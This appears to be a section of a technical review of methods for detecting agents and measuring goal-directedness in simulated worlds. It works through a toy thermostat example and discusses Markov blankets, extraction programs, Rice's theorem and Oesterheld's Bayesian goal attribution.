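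- The score is zero for any utility that the candidate's actions can't affect.
- If a decision influences a distant outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the score for those variables, allowing any utility over them, is at least as high as for the outcome. An agent that aims at next week must therefore also appear to aim at tomorrow.

The multiplier can be negative, so the goal of reaching 2.5 degrees and the goal of staying as far from it as possible get the same score. The thermostat and the backwards thermostat both score 10 × log 2, or 6.9, over ten steps. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than chance, which amounts to assuming that systems try to succeed.

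The experiments use a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge. The candidate starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, while a wind sometimes carries it an extra square upward. It gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for falling off the cliff, and loses 1 on any other square. In one experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal and measured the MEG of the best policy for each size, first for the true reward and then for the utility that a small neural network found to predict that policy best.

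| Length of the goal in squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the fitted utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy was trying to. (The paper's text describes the score as falling steadily as the goal grows, but the score for the true reward rises slightly at the last step.) The fitted score stays high because each policy heads for the nearest goal squares, as if those were its only goal. The search for a fitted utility can miss the best one, so the fitted score can be lower than the score for the true reward, as it is in the first row.

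In the other experiment, the policies took a random action some fraction of the time. When that fraction was 0.1, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the fitted utility. At 0.5, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 seems severe for a policy that is usually right. The score probably fell so far because maximum entropy policies rarely make serious mistakes, whereas these policies were as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else. The score thus depends heavily on the assumed pattern of errors, as the Bayesian comparison did.

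Both experiments started from policies that were good at something. Neither included a deterministic but aimless policy for comparison, which matters because a high score may reflect only determinism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility over its own actions. It recommends measuring goals over other variables, such as the candidate's position, but a deterministic system may make those variables predictable too.

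The other weakness is that a system can score well by accident. Suppose the thermostat's switch jams in the "on" position while the temperature is 0. For the first three steps, heating is the single best action for a target of 2.5, so the jammed switch scores 3 × log 2, the same as the working thermostat. Starting both at 5 degrees would immediately show the difference. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that the score covers only the situations a policy encounters, and suggests combining it with interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues.

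The more recent *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "goal-directedness" in a different sense, to mean how fully a language model uses its abilities on a task it is given, such as arranging blocks. Most models did not use their abilities fully, and encouragement helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, since replaced by newer models, came closest. The test requires knowing in advance which system to test and what its goal is. A thermostat would arguably pass it perfectly, because it has no unused abilities.

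### A model of the world as a sign

A system that adapts must register what its actions do. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt argued in 2024 that robust agents learn causal models of the world. Their later paper with two colleagues, *General agents contain world models*, shows how to recover such a model from an agent's choices. If every capable agent has one, it might serve as an internal sign of agency.

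The theorem concerns agents that accept goals with up to n stages, such as "reach the engineer, then raise the alarm". For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. Suppose a heater works with an unknown probability P on each try. We ask the agent to bring about either "at most 30 successes in 50 tries" or "more than 30", and its first move shows which it treats as more likely. We can then estimate P by varying the threshold until the agent's choice switches.

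The error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5, a perfect agent for goals of 51 stages must encode it to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one, but on goals of 5,001 stages, must encode it to within about 0.03. So even an unreliable agent needs an accurate model to carry out long plans. The model can still be inaccurate about rare events, though. If P is 0.001, the first agent's error could be six times P.

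The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent observes completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption and extends the result to less general agents, using goals that combine only two alternatives.

Agents that care only about the next moment are an exception, because *General agents contain world models* proves that even a perfect one can leave the probabilities completely undetermined. The thermostat only has to select the action that is better now, so the absence of a world model wouldn't show that it lacks a goal. The presence of a world model doesn't prove agency either, since a weather forecasting program contains a good model of the atmosphere but has no goal. The recovery method also requires a candidate that accepts thousands of instructions, so it can't be used on a spider, which accepts none.

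### Systems whose rules change

Another possible sign is a change in the system's own rules. *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency* (Kagan et al., 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, sorts systems into three classes. Class I systems turn inputs directly into outputs and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states that serve as memory but follow fixed rules. In Class III systems, past activity changes the rules themselves. Kagan et al. hold that agency requires Class III dynamics, although these alone are not enough.

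The threshold controller in the thermostat world belongs to Class I. Harder cases depend on what counts as a rule. A person's brain changes with experience, which suggests Class III, but in an environment program fixed instructions update the brain as data, which fits Class II. A network with fixed weights and a large memory can adapt without changing its weights, so it might meet Kenton and colleagues' criterion while failing this condition. The hierarchy is useful once somebody has separated the rules from the memory, but a program doesn't have to separate them in the same way.

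*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (October 2026) uses an intervention test to measure influence in both directions between a system and its surroundings. The test chooses between two interventions at random and compares the responses using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The divergence is 0 when both interventions produce the same distribution of responses. If the interventions are equally likely, it is 1 bit when no response occurs under both.

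In the thermostat world, we could toss a coin to set the temperature to 2 or 3. The controller heats in one case and cools in the other, so the divergence is 1 bit. Setting the heater on or off determines whether the temperature rises or falls, which gives 1 bit in the other direction. Since the influence is symmetrical, we can't tell from these values which side is regulating the other. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* uses further features of the exchange to identify agency, including how selective and persistent it is. The experimenter still has to decide beforehand where the system ends and its surroundings begin.

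## When the program marks no boundary around the agent

Every test so far requires someone to separate the candidate from its surroundings and decide which signals are its inputs and outputs. This was easy in the thermostat world because the controller was a separate procedure. Searching the code for such procedures could automate this step, but only for agents that the program puts in their own procedures.

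The search would fail on compiled code, because compilers often rearrange a program to make it run faster. Many copy a short procedure straight into the main loop, so the controller is no longer a separate piece of code, even though the temperatures stay the same. We could try to remove such differences by first reducing every program to a standard form, such as the shortest program with the same output. But nobody can compute that form in general, and shortening the code can delete the agent we are looking for. The shorter version of the thermostat world, for example, has no heater or controller.

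### What Rice's theorem rules out

Suppose we require the verdict on whether a program contains an agent to depend only on what the program computes, not on how it is written. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide such a property for every program unless all programs have it or none do.

No algorithm can tell, for every environment program, whether its world will ever contain a shopkeeper. For any program M, we can write an environment program that shows an empty square while it runs M in the background, one step at a time. If M ever stops, a shopkeeper walks into the square and opens her shop. A detector that could tell whether this world ever contains a shopkeeper could also tell whether M ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every M. The same construction works for thermostats and pebbles, so the obstacle isn't specific to agents.

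The theorem rules out only a detector that always answers, is always right, and covers every program for all time. We can still find out whether a shopkeeper appears in the first million steps by running the program for that long, provided we have a computable test for shopkeepers to apply to the result. If we keep running the program, we will eventually confirm any shopkeeper who appears, but we may never be able to confirm that none will.

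Replacing the yes or no with a probability doesn't get around Rice's theorem, because a score that always fell on the correct side of one half would decide the question. But the theorem doesn't prevent a score from being right about most of the programs we meet, or right on average. We can also limit the search, for instance to the roughly two trillion descriptions of at most 40 bits, running each for at most a second. A successful search shows that a short description of an agent exists, while a failed one shows only that there was none within the limits. The length of the shortest description is uncomputable in the same one-sided way, since we might find a shorter program later but can't in general prove that none exists.

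### Reading a candidate out of the world's state

If the code has no reliable boundaries, we can look for agents in the program's states as it runs. An extraction program reads a candidate's observations, actions or internal states from the state of the larger world. For the thermostat, it might read the observation from the temperature variable and the action from the heater variable. In the program without a heater, the extraction program could still recover an action from the next change in temperature, reporting "heat" after a rise and "cool" after a fall.

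Since there are endless extraction programs, some will make almost anything look purposeful by luck. We can correct for this in the same way as for the choice of goal, by subtracting the length of the extraction program E:

net score = g(π_E | U) − K(U) − K(E).

Here π_E is the policy that E extracts, and g is that policy's rarity in bits. If every extracted policy were a random draw, the chance that any combination of E and U reached a net score of x bits would be at most 2^−x, by the same argument as before.

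This penalty is larger than the thermostat's score. If the world's state has 1,024 variables, pointing to one of them takes 10 bits, so pointing to the temperature and the heater takes 20. That lowers the thermostat's net score from 2 bits to −18. The Go program in the earlier example had at least 200 bits left after subtracting the bits needed to describe its goal, so it would still have at least 180. The same thermostat also scores lower in a larger world, because pointing to its variables takes more bits, although nothing about the thermostat has changed. So a low score means that we lack good evidence for this candidate, and we shouldn't conclude from it that there is no agent.

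Conway's Game of Life is a cleaner case because the object to be found is exactly defined. It is a cellular automaton in which a filled cell stays filled if two or three of its eight neighbours are filled, and an empty cell fills if exactly three are. A glider is a small pattern that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. In the essay *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, the pseudonymous writer Squark imagines an agent that lives in the Game of Life and wants as many gliders as possible, and asks what this goal would mean in an arbitrary universe.

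Squark represents a universe as an infinite string of bits and fixes an encoding, f, that pairs each string with one history of the Life grid, including histories that break Life's rules. Gliders in the parts of the history that follow the rules raise a universe's score, and cells that violate the rules lower it. The agent then averages this score over all universes, weighted as in the Solomonoff mixture.

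One reader asked how this could recognize a Game of Life running on a laptop in our universe. Squark replied that if P is a program that computes our universe, there is also a program h that reads the cells from the laptop's memory and writes them in the format f takes as input. The mixture already includes the program that runs P and then h, with a weight of roughly 2 to the power of minus their combined length. Nobody has to supply the extraction program, because the mixture contains all of them.

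Another reader objected that f would have to do most of the glider-finding. The laptop example partly answers this, since h does the finding and f can be simple. But the weights still depend on f. Switching to another encoding can change the weights by a factor of about 2^K, where K is the length of a program that translates between the two encodings. If K is 20, that is about a million. The reader pointed out that a bad choice does limited harm in prediction, because evidence soon corrects it, but no observation can correct a mistaken weight on what to value. Squark replied that the choice of reference machine has an equally large effect, which is true but does little to resolve the objection.

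Squark also assumed that h is short because the cells are "naturally" encoded in the laptop, but did not estimate its length. A bigger difficulty for finding agents is that h needs a criterion for recognizing them. It is easy to check whether a stretch of cells is a glider, but checking whether a stretch of observations and actions belongs to an agent requires one of the scores from the earlier tests, with its weaknesses.

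### The computation in the rock

Philosophers described the problem of unlimited extraction long before anyone proposed penalizing it. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states by fixed rules. A rock and the thermostat's heater can illustrate his argument. Because outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states at ten successive steps r₁ to r₁₀. The heater was on at steps 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and off at the others. If we define "on" as being in r₁, r₂, r₃, r₅, r₇ or r₉, and "off" as being in one of the other four, the rock goes through the same sequence as the heater. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules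 matched the program's steps.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that to implement a program, a system must do more than match one actual run. It *would* also have to have gone through the right states if it had started differently or received other inputs. Putnam's definition covers only ten states of the rock, and it doesn't specify what the "heater" would do at 5 degrees. Chalmers found that this requirement is still too weak for machines without inputs, since a rock with a clock and a dial attached can meet it. He therefore also required that the parts of the program's state correspond to separate parts of the physical system, and that these parts affect one another as the program prescribes.

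Anyone with the environment program can check this requirement by setting the temperature to 5 and running the world from there. The thermostat's extraction program will still give sensible readings, while the rock's will give nonsense or no readings at all.

Another reply compares description lengths. Putnam's mapping is a list with one entry for each moment, so after a million steps it is about a million bits long, while the thermostat's extraction program stays short. The list contains all the information about the heater, and the rock's states serve only to number its entries.

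But the mapping can contain the agent's own program instead of a list. Imagine a thermometer in a garden with no heater nearby. An extraction program reads the temperature as the candidate's observation and reports the action "heat" at 2 or below and "cool" at 3 or above. The extracted policy is exactly the thermostat's, with the same rarity of 4 bits, and it gives the right answer at any temperature we set. Yet the entire controller is in the extraction program. A longer extraction program could extract a chess-playing policy from a pebble in the same way.

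Charging for length defeats this trick, at least for the complexity form of g. If E computes the actions from the observations by itself, then E is already a program for the policy, apart from a few bits c, so K(π) ≤ K(E) + c. And g can't exceed K(π) − K(U), because the simplest policy that does as well as π is no longer than π. Putting these together gives

g − K(E) ≤ c − K(U).

So however well the pebble plays, its score can't exceed a small constant once we subtract the complexity of E. An extraction program that only points to a real chess computer may be thousands of bits shorter than the chess program, which leaves a high score after the subtraction. If complexity includes running time, as in Kosoy's realistic version, we have to count the extraction program's running time as well. Otherwise a short program that searches for good moves could play the whole game inside the mapping with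 little penalty.

We should also be able to edit the action and see an effect. In the thermostat world, we can overwrite the heater setting and the temperature will change. The garden has no such setting, because the "action" exists only in our interpretation.

### Letting the dynamics draw the line

An extraction program can take any shape, so it would help if the world's own workings suggested where one thing ends and another begins. A Markov blanket is a set of variables b that separates the variables inside it, z, from those outside it, s, in the sense that

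p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) · p(z | b).

Once we know the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside. Suppose the thermostat's switch sometimes sticks. If we learn that the switch is on, we will think cold weather somewhat more likely. But if we already know every sensor reading and every heater setting, we can learn nothing more about the weather from the switch's position. The readings and settings form a blanket around the switch, and they are also the interface we would have chosen by hand.

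Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets to simplify calculations in statistical models. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others who work on the free energy principle have since used them to mark where an organism ends. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg et al., 2022) objects that this confuses a feature of a model with a physical boundary in the world. The blankets in a model depend on which variables it includes.

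There are also far too many Markov blankets. In a row of cells where each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours, a single cell at a single moment has a blanket of ten others: the three earlier cells that determine it, the three later cells it helps determine, and the four other cells that affect those later cells. It has this blanket whatever the cells are doing. Even a good blanket may have no agent inside it. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* gives the example of a rock, whose boundary is fairly clear and usually lasts longer than that of a living thing.

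An agent's boundary also has to move with the agent. Abram Demski, in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets can't do this. Suppose the variables in our model describe small regions of space at particular times. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* uses the example of a grasshopper that may hop either way, depending on what it senses. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, chosen before we know which way the grasshopper goes. A blanket that encloses only one landing place may miss the grasshopper, and one that encloses both will include empty grass.

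Demski withdrew the conclusion after a reader pointed out that a blanket can consist of variables such as "the temperature at the surface of the skin", wherever the skin is. The mathematical definition then still works, but computing these variables requires locating the skin. The rule that computes them from the state of every small region is an extraction program, possibly a long one. Demski also notes that such variables needn't belong to the original causal model, which makes it harder to say which are inputs and which are outputs.

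Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, try to find moving Markov blankets automatically. They accept that blankets are too common to define objects, so they choose the division that gives the simplest account of the whole system. Their algorithm labels each small element of the system "environment", "boundary" or "inside". An element's label can change over time, but not directly from inside to environment. The algorithm summarizes each group with a few hidden variables and allows no direct influence between the inside and the environment. It alternates between improving the labels and improving the summary. Because this process can settle on a poor answer, Beck and Ramstead run it at least ten times and keep the result that fits best after allowing for complexity.

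They tried it on four simulated systems:

- In Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass on each other's momentum, the most common answer treated the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. Another common answer made the still balls the boundary between a ball on the left and a ball on the right. An older method with fixed blankets always found one object centred on the middle ball.
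- On a burning fuse, the algorithm labelled the flame as an object and followed it along the fuse, with a boundary at its front and back. Some runs instead chose the burnt part of the fuse, but these fitted less well.
- The Lorenz system is a single point that circles chaotically around one centre and then another. The algorithm called the point "object" near one centre and "environment" near the other.
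- In a simulation of particles that gather into something like a cell, the algorithm could use up to eleven objects and used five. It gave the membrane a new label when the membrane changed shape, and some particles kept switching between labels as they moved around the nucleus.

Detecting the flame is impressive, since no particle of the fuse stays in it for long. But this is still far from finding agents, because the algorithm does not test for goals, and a flame and a swinging ball presumably have none. Beck and Ramstead point out that the statistics of a blanket contain the "policy" of the environment as well as that of the object, so a blanket around the thermostat is equally a blanket around the room. We still need another test to tell which side the agent is on, if either. They also count two objects as the same type whenever their blankets behave alike, so a planner and a lookup table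 with the same blanket behavior would be the same type.

### Boundaries that somebody keeps up

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch splits the boundary by direction of influence. He divides the world into an environment E, a passive boundary P through which the environment affects the system, an active boundary A through which the system affects the environment, and an interior V, which he calls the viscera. For the thermostat, E could be the room, P the sensor, A the heater setting and V the switch.

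Critch doesn't expect the separation to be perfect, so he measures leaks. The leak inwards at time t, which he calls infiltration, is

I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t).

Infiltration is the number of bits of information that the environment provides about the system's next state once we know the system's interior and boundary. Suppose the air is damp at half of all steps, at random, and dampness makes the switch do the opposite of what the sensor signals. The sensor doesn't register the damp, so the infiltration is 1 bit per step. Exfiltration measures leaks in the other direction.

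These measures fail when an environment program is deterministic and we know its starting state. Nothing about the run is then uncertain, so no part of the world can give us information about any other. All leaks are zero, and every division of the world counts as a perfect boundary. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* makes the same observation about blankets in a model that already includes every fact. To get useful measurements, we have to vary the starting state or edit the program during the run. The size of the leaks then depends on which variations we try, and a boundary can look excellent because we tried none that would cause a leak.

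Critch also requires the system to make decisions that maintain its boundary. To express this, he looks for a decision rule that continues to predict the system's next interior and actions well from its present interior and boundary. A cell repairing its membrane fits such a rule, but an undisturbed rock also fits one, "stay as you are", for centuries. Critch avoids the word "agent" because he is interested in living systems, which he thinks are often not very agentic.

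The glider is an exact example of a pattern that maintains a boundary. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Randall Beer includes both the filled cells that most people would call the glider and the ring of empty cells around them, because the pattern can reproduce itself only if those cells are empty. The boundary is therefore set by what the glider needs to continue. The 24 cells immediately outside it can each be filled or empty, which gives 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible disturbances.

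Beer tried all of them on both of the glider's basic shapes. The disturbance destroyed one shape in 99.57% of cases and the other in 99.87%. The glider survives the rest, roughly 72,000 disturbances for the first shape and 22,000 for the second, sometimes by turning to move in another direction. Beer calls the set of interactions it can survive its "cognitive domain", a term he takes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. He admits that this use of "cognitive" is controversial. A later paper by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, derives the conditions for a glider's survival from its own organization.

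So the dynamics can supply a well-motivated boundary, at least for something small enough to test exhaustively. This doesn't show that the glider is trying to survive. A disturbance may well turn it toward a collision, and nothing in its workings takes account of that. Beer also agrees with Maturana and Varela that an observer has to distinguish the glider from its background before this analysis can begin.

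### Moving the thermostat's boundary

If several boundaries are defensible, the verdict may depend on which one we choose. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can measure agency only relative to a frame, by which they mean a set of choices that the system itself doesn't settle. A frame fixes four things:

- which parts of the world are inside the system and which are outside;
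- the reference by which we judge whether the system is the source of its own actions, such as a set of causal variables;
- what makes a goal meaningful, since a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to want 20 degrees;
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting, since one observer may call any response to a new input an adaptation while another sees only a fixed rule at work.

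Moving the boundary changes the results for the thermostat. The table uses the ten-step run, the same goals as before, and devices with free probabilities. The goal for the controller, with or without its heater, is 2.5 degrees, and the goal for the room is to follow the heater.

| Inside the boundary | Input | Output | Probability of "agent" | Rarity in bits | What reversing the heater changes |
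| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The controller | temperature | heater setting | 0.70 | 4 | the surroundings |
| The controller and heater | temperature | warming or cooling | 0.70 | 4 | the candidate |
| The room and heater | heater setting | rise or fall | 0.76 | 2 | the candidate |
| Everything | none | none | 0.50 | 0 | the candidate |

The room scores higher than the controller on the Bayesian comparison but lower on rarity. When the boundary encloses everything, there are no outputs to predict and no choices to make, so the probability stays at its starting value and the rarity is zero. A whole world therefore can't qualify as an agent under these tests, even if it contains many agents.

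Including the heater doesn't affect either number, but it changes the test of adaptation. With the heater outside the boundary, the controller failed Kenton and colleagues' test because it didn't adapt to the rewiring. If the heater is part of the candidate, the same rewiring damages the candidate, and failing after damage doesn't show that it has no goals, just as we don't conclude that a woman has no goals when a cut nerve in her arm makes her drop her cup.

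Abel and colleagues mention another case where the boundary matters, a learning program that uses a random number generator. The program's choices are random if the generator is inside the boundary, but deterministic if it is outside, because its numbers are then just another input. Only a deterministic policy can be uniquely optimal in McGregor and colleagues' sense, so the same program can pass or fail that test depending on where we draw the boundary.

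Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and acknowledge that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. I disagree only with their description of the choices as arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on the frame, but it has a definite value once the frame is specified, and some frames are far more convenient than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain. Counting the length of the extraction program against a candidate agent is a choice of that kind, and it rules out the thermometer that "controls" its garden. It doesn't settle whether the agent is the controller alone or the controller with its heater, because the two take about equally long to describe.

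### Agents in pieces, copies and layers

Many agents may have no single correct boundary. Abel and colleagues repeat Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick can be part of the person when she feels her way with it, and an object when she examines it. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* concludes from an analysis of Markov blankets that the mind has nested boundaries, some of which include things outside the body. Clark also says in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that blankets don't pick out a unique or fixed boundary, and he regards this as a strength.

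Candidates can be nested, so several may pass a test of agency at once, such as a cell in the shopkeeper's body, the shopkeeper, and the company that owns the shop. Describing one as an agent is compatible with describing the others as agents, so we can't use the length of the descriptions to choose among them. Keeping all three does no harm if we only want to make predictions. But somebody who wants to satisfy everyone's preferences has to decide whether a company with a hundred employees adds a hundred agents to the total or a hundred and one, and drawing boundaries doesn't answer that.

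When an agent has copies, we have to decide whether to count places or programs. If the same chess program runs on 1,024 computers, an extraction program needs 10 bits to specify one of them, but it could describe what they have in common without choosing one. Critch observes that an agent following functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a function that may run in many places, draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the function. He adds that this replaces the problem of drawing the boundary with that of deciding when two slightly different programs count as the same one. Kosoy's bridge transform also starts from programs, while Oesterheld considers every region of space.

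An agent may also keep its form while replacing its material. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) argues that living things continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so organisms do not have stable blankets. An extraction program that listed the shopkeeper's atoms would be enormous and would lose track of her as she breathed and ate. One that followed her shape and organization could be much shorter and keep working for years, but it would have to allow for growth, illness and haircuts. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm gave the simulated membrane a new label after one change of shape. A detector that did the same to people would treat a child and the adult she grew into as two different agents.

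Two agents can become hard to separate for a while. Critch describes two single-celled paramecia that open their membranes to exchange DNA. By his measure, information leaks through both boundaries during the exchange. He doesn't regard this as a violation, because each cell opens according to its own decision rule. But we can apply that judgement only if we already know which rule belongs to which cell.

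## Scoring every piece of a world state by the goals that would explain it

The two paramecia were hard to separate only while they exchanged DNA, but many candidate agents in a program may never have a clear boundary. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines intelligence without a permanent boundary between agent and environment. Orseau and Ring place a block of bits in a universe, let the universe run, and value the block by the future it leads to.

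Call the block π₁, and let π₂, π₃ and so on be what the universe turns it into at later steps. Its value is

V(π₁) = E_ρ[ Σ_{t≥2} γ_t · u(π₁, …, π_t) ].

Here u is the utility of the history so far, γ_t is the weight of step t, and ρ gives the probabilities of the possible futures. The best agent is the block with the highest value among all blocks of at most ℓ bits, where ℓ is the number of bits its programmers are willing to write. This limit applies only to the first block. After that, the universe determines how large the agent is, how fast it computes and whether it survives. By contrast, MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) points out that AIXI defines rationality using an agent far bigger than its environment.

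Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a square of cells in the Game of Life. The utility is 1 at every step where a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", still exists. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart, so the best square may be one that learns about gliders and avoids them. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may blur or disappear.

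The definition gives the value of a known block for a known goal, but a detector has to find both. A high value isn't evidence of agency. In an otherwise empty grid, four filled cells in a square never change, so a heart of that shape gets the highest possible value without doing anything. We also can't expect to read the goal off the block, because the best block doesn't have to represent its utility function anywhere. Orseau and Ring list "What is an agent?" among the questions their framework lets us discuss but doesn't answer.

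They also admit that we know very little about ρ, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the framework has no rule for working it out. That gap doesn't affect anyone who already has the environment program. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), which models an agent computed by its environment, goes back to marking the agent's input, output and internal regions in the definition.

### A goal as a hypothesis about a choice

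Oesterheld models the world as a cellular automaton and asks which goals would explain the contents of a region of it. A candidate, which he calls a structure, is any finite set of cells together with their contents at one time step. The cells needn't be next to each other or form a recognizable object, so he doesn't have to find a Markov blanket or an extraction program first.

In a purely physical world, a structure has no "true intentions" apart from its physical arrangement. Oesterheld therefore treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "maximizing u was the goal of an entity that chose this structure". Nobody needs to have actually chosen it. The second statement describes a process that could have produced the structure, which lets him apply Bayes' rule to a structure s at time step i:

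P(u | s@i) = P(s@i | u) · P(u) / P(s@i).

- P(u) is the prior probability of the goal. Oesterheld suggests Solomonoff's weighting by length.
- P(s@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wants to maximize u would fill these cells with s at step i. Structures that serve the goal better get higher values, and the values for all possible ways of filling the cells add up to 1.
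- P(s@i) is the sum of P(s@i | u) · P(u) over all goals, which makes the posteriors add up to 1.

The time step matters because each utility function covers the whole history of the world. If two identical structures at different times had to share a utility function, neither could care about its own happiness without caring equally about the other's.

We could find out how well a structure serves a goal by replacing it with each alternative in turn and running the world from there. This is roughly what Orseau and Ring calculate, and Oesterheld notes the close connection.

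### A thermostat made of two cells

The following example and its probabilities are invented for this report, not taken from Oesterheld. Suppose two cells control the heater in the thermostat world. The left cell determines what the heater does at 2 degrees or below, and the right cell determines what it does at 3 degrees or above. A 1 means "heat" and a 0 means "cool". As before, the temperature starts at 0 and the world runs for ten steps.

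The three possible goals are a constant utility, with a prior of 1/2, and "as cold as possible" and "close to 2.5", with priors of 1/4 each. For a given goal, the chooser picks each structure that isn't among the best with probability 0.05, and the best structures share the remaining probability equally. This gives the following likelihoods.

| Cells | Temperature | Constant | Cold | Close to 2.5 |
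| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | settles between 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 00 | keeps falling | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 01 | keeps falling | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 11 | keeps rising | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the thermostat (10), we multiply each likelihood by its prior and get 0.125, 0.0125 and 0.2125, which sum to 0.35. The posterior for "close to 2.5" is 0.2125 / 0.35, or about 61%.

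| Cells | Constant | Cold | Close to 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35.7% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| 00 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 01 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 11 | 83.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The evidence that 00 wants cold is weaker than the evidence that 10 wants 2.5 degrees, because 01 makes the room just as cold, so a chooser who wanted cold could have picked either 00 or 01. The constant utility gets most of the weight for 11, but only because the list of utilities doesn't include "as hot as possible".

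Oesterheld defines a structure's welfare in a history h as the posterior-weighted average utility, Σ_u P(u | s@i) · u(h). Suppose a goal is worth 1 if the history achieves it and 0 otherwise, and the constant utility is 0. The thermostat's welfare is then 0.607 if the room stays near 2.5 degrees, and 0.036 if the heater later breaks and the room freezes.

### Entropy and empty space

Many structures increase entropy, but Oesterheld doesn't want to say that they all prefer it, since entropy would increase with or without them. His formula avoids that conclusion. Suppose the heater gives off the same waste heat in every setting. A chooser who wants waste heat has no reason to prefer any of the four structures, so each has a likelihood of 0.25, the same as under the constant utility. The waste-heat goal takes longer to state than a constant, so its prior is lower, and it scores below the constant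 whatever the two cells contain.

Oesterheld also relies on the constant utility to account for structures that aren't agents, as the Bayesian comparison did with devices. He requires each structure's posteriors to add up to 1, after considering an alternative in which a structure could have several goals or none, as a person can have several diseases or none. He hopes that "meaningless" structures will get high posteriors only for constant utilities.

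A region's score depends on how an indifferent chooser behaves. For an empty region of 1,000 cells, the goal "this region is empty at step i" might take 100 bits to state, including the region's location. A chooser with that goal is almost certain to leave the region empty, while an indifferent chooser that fills cells by tossing coins does so with probability 2^−1000. If the indifferent chooser's constant utility has a prior of 1/2, the formula favours "wants to be empty" by about 2^901 to 1. niplav raises a similar problem for preference utilitarianism, which is that every physical system in equilibrium seems to have what it wants if we go by behaviour alone.

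We could instead make the indifferent chooser more likely to pick simple patterns. If it leaves the region empty with probability 2^−20, the constant utility is favoured by about 2^79 to 1. Oesterheld's formula allows either choice. He warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula.

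Even constant utility functions can affect the total. Oesterheld considers restricting all utilities to the range from 0 to 1, partly because doubling a utility function doubles its weight in the sum without changing the preferences it represents. But "always 0" and "always 1" are about equally simple and predict the same choices, so a pebble with only these two utility functions would have a welfare of about 1/2. That is more than the welfare of a woman whose life gave her a utility of 1/3. With a range from −1 to 1, the pebble's welfare would be 0.

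### One thermostat, 262,144 regions

Oesterheld calculates the total welfare of a history by adding up the welfare of every structure at every time step. Many of these structures overlap. If the two-cell thermostat is part of a grid of 20 cells, 262,144 (2^18) regions contain both of its cells. Suppose the other 18 cells affect none of the three goals, and the chooser fills them by tossing coins. Each additional cell then halves the likelihood under every goal, which leaves the posteriors unchanged. Each of the 262,144 regions therefore has a 61% probability of having 2.5 degrees as its goal, and all of them count toward the total.

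This matters mainly because it multiplies different agents' welfare by different numbers. In a grid of N cells, an agent that needs k of them is contained in 2^(N−k) regions, so an agent of 100 cells would count 1,024 times as much as one of 110. The gap might be smaller if the larger agent could lose a few cells and still work, because some regions that contain only part of it would then qualify too.

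*Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* (Tomasik, 2015) describes the same problem for people. One region contains Tomasik's body, another also contains a cubic centimetre of air in front of his forehead, and a third contains his body and some air in front of his little finger. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, and so about 2^(10^80) sets of atoms. Requiring the atoms to be connected would exclude a system made of half his brain and half of someone else's on the other side of the planet, but it would keep all the regions that add air to his body.

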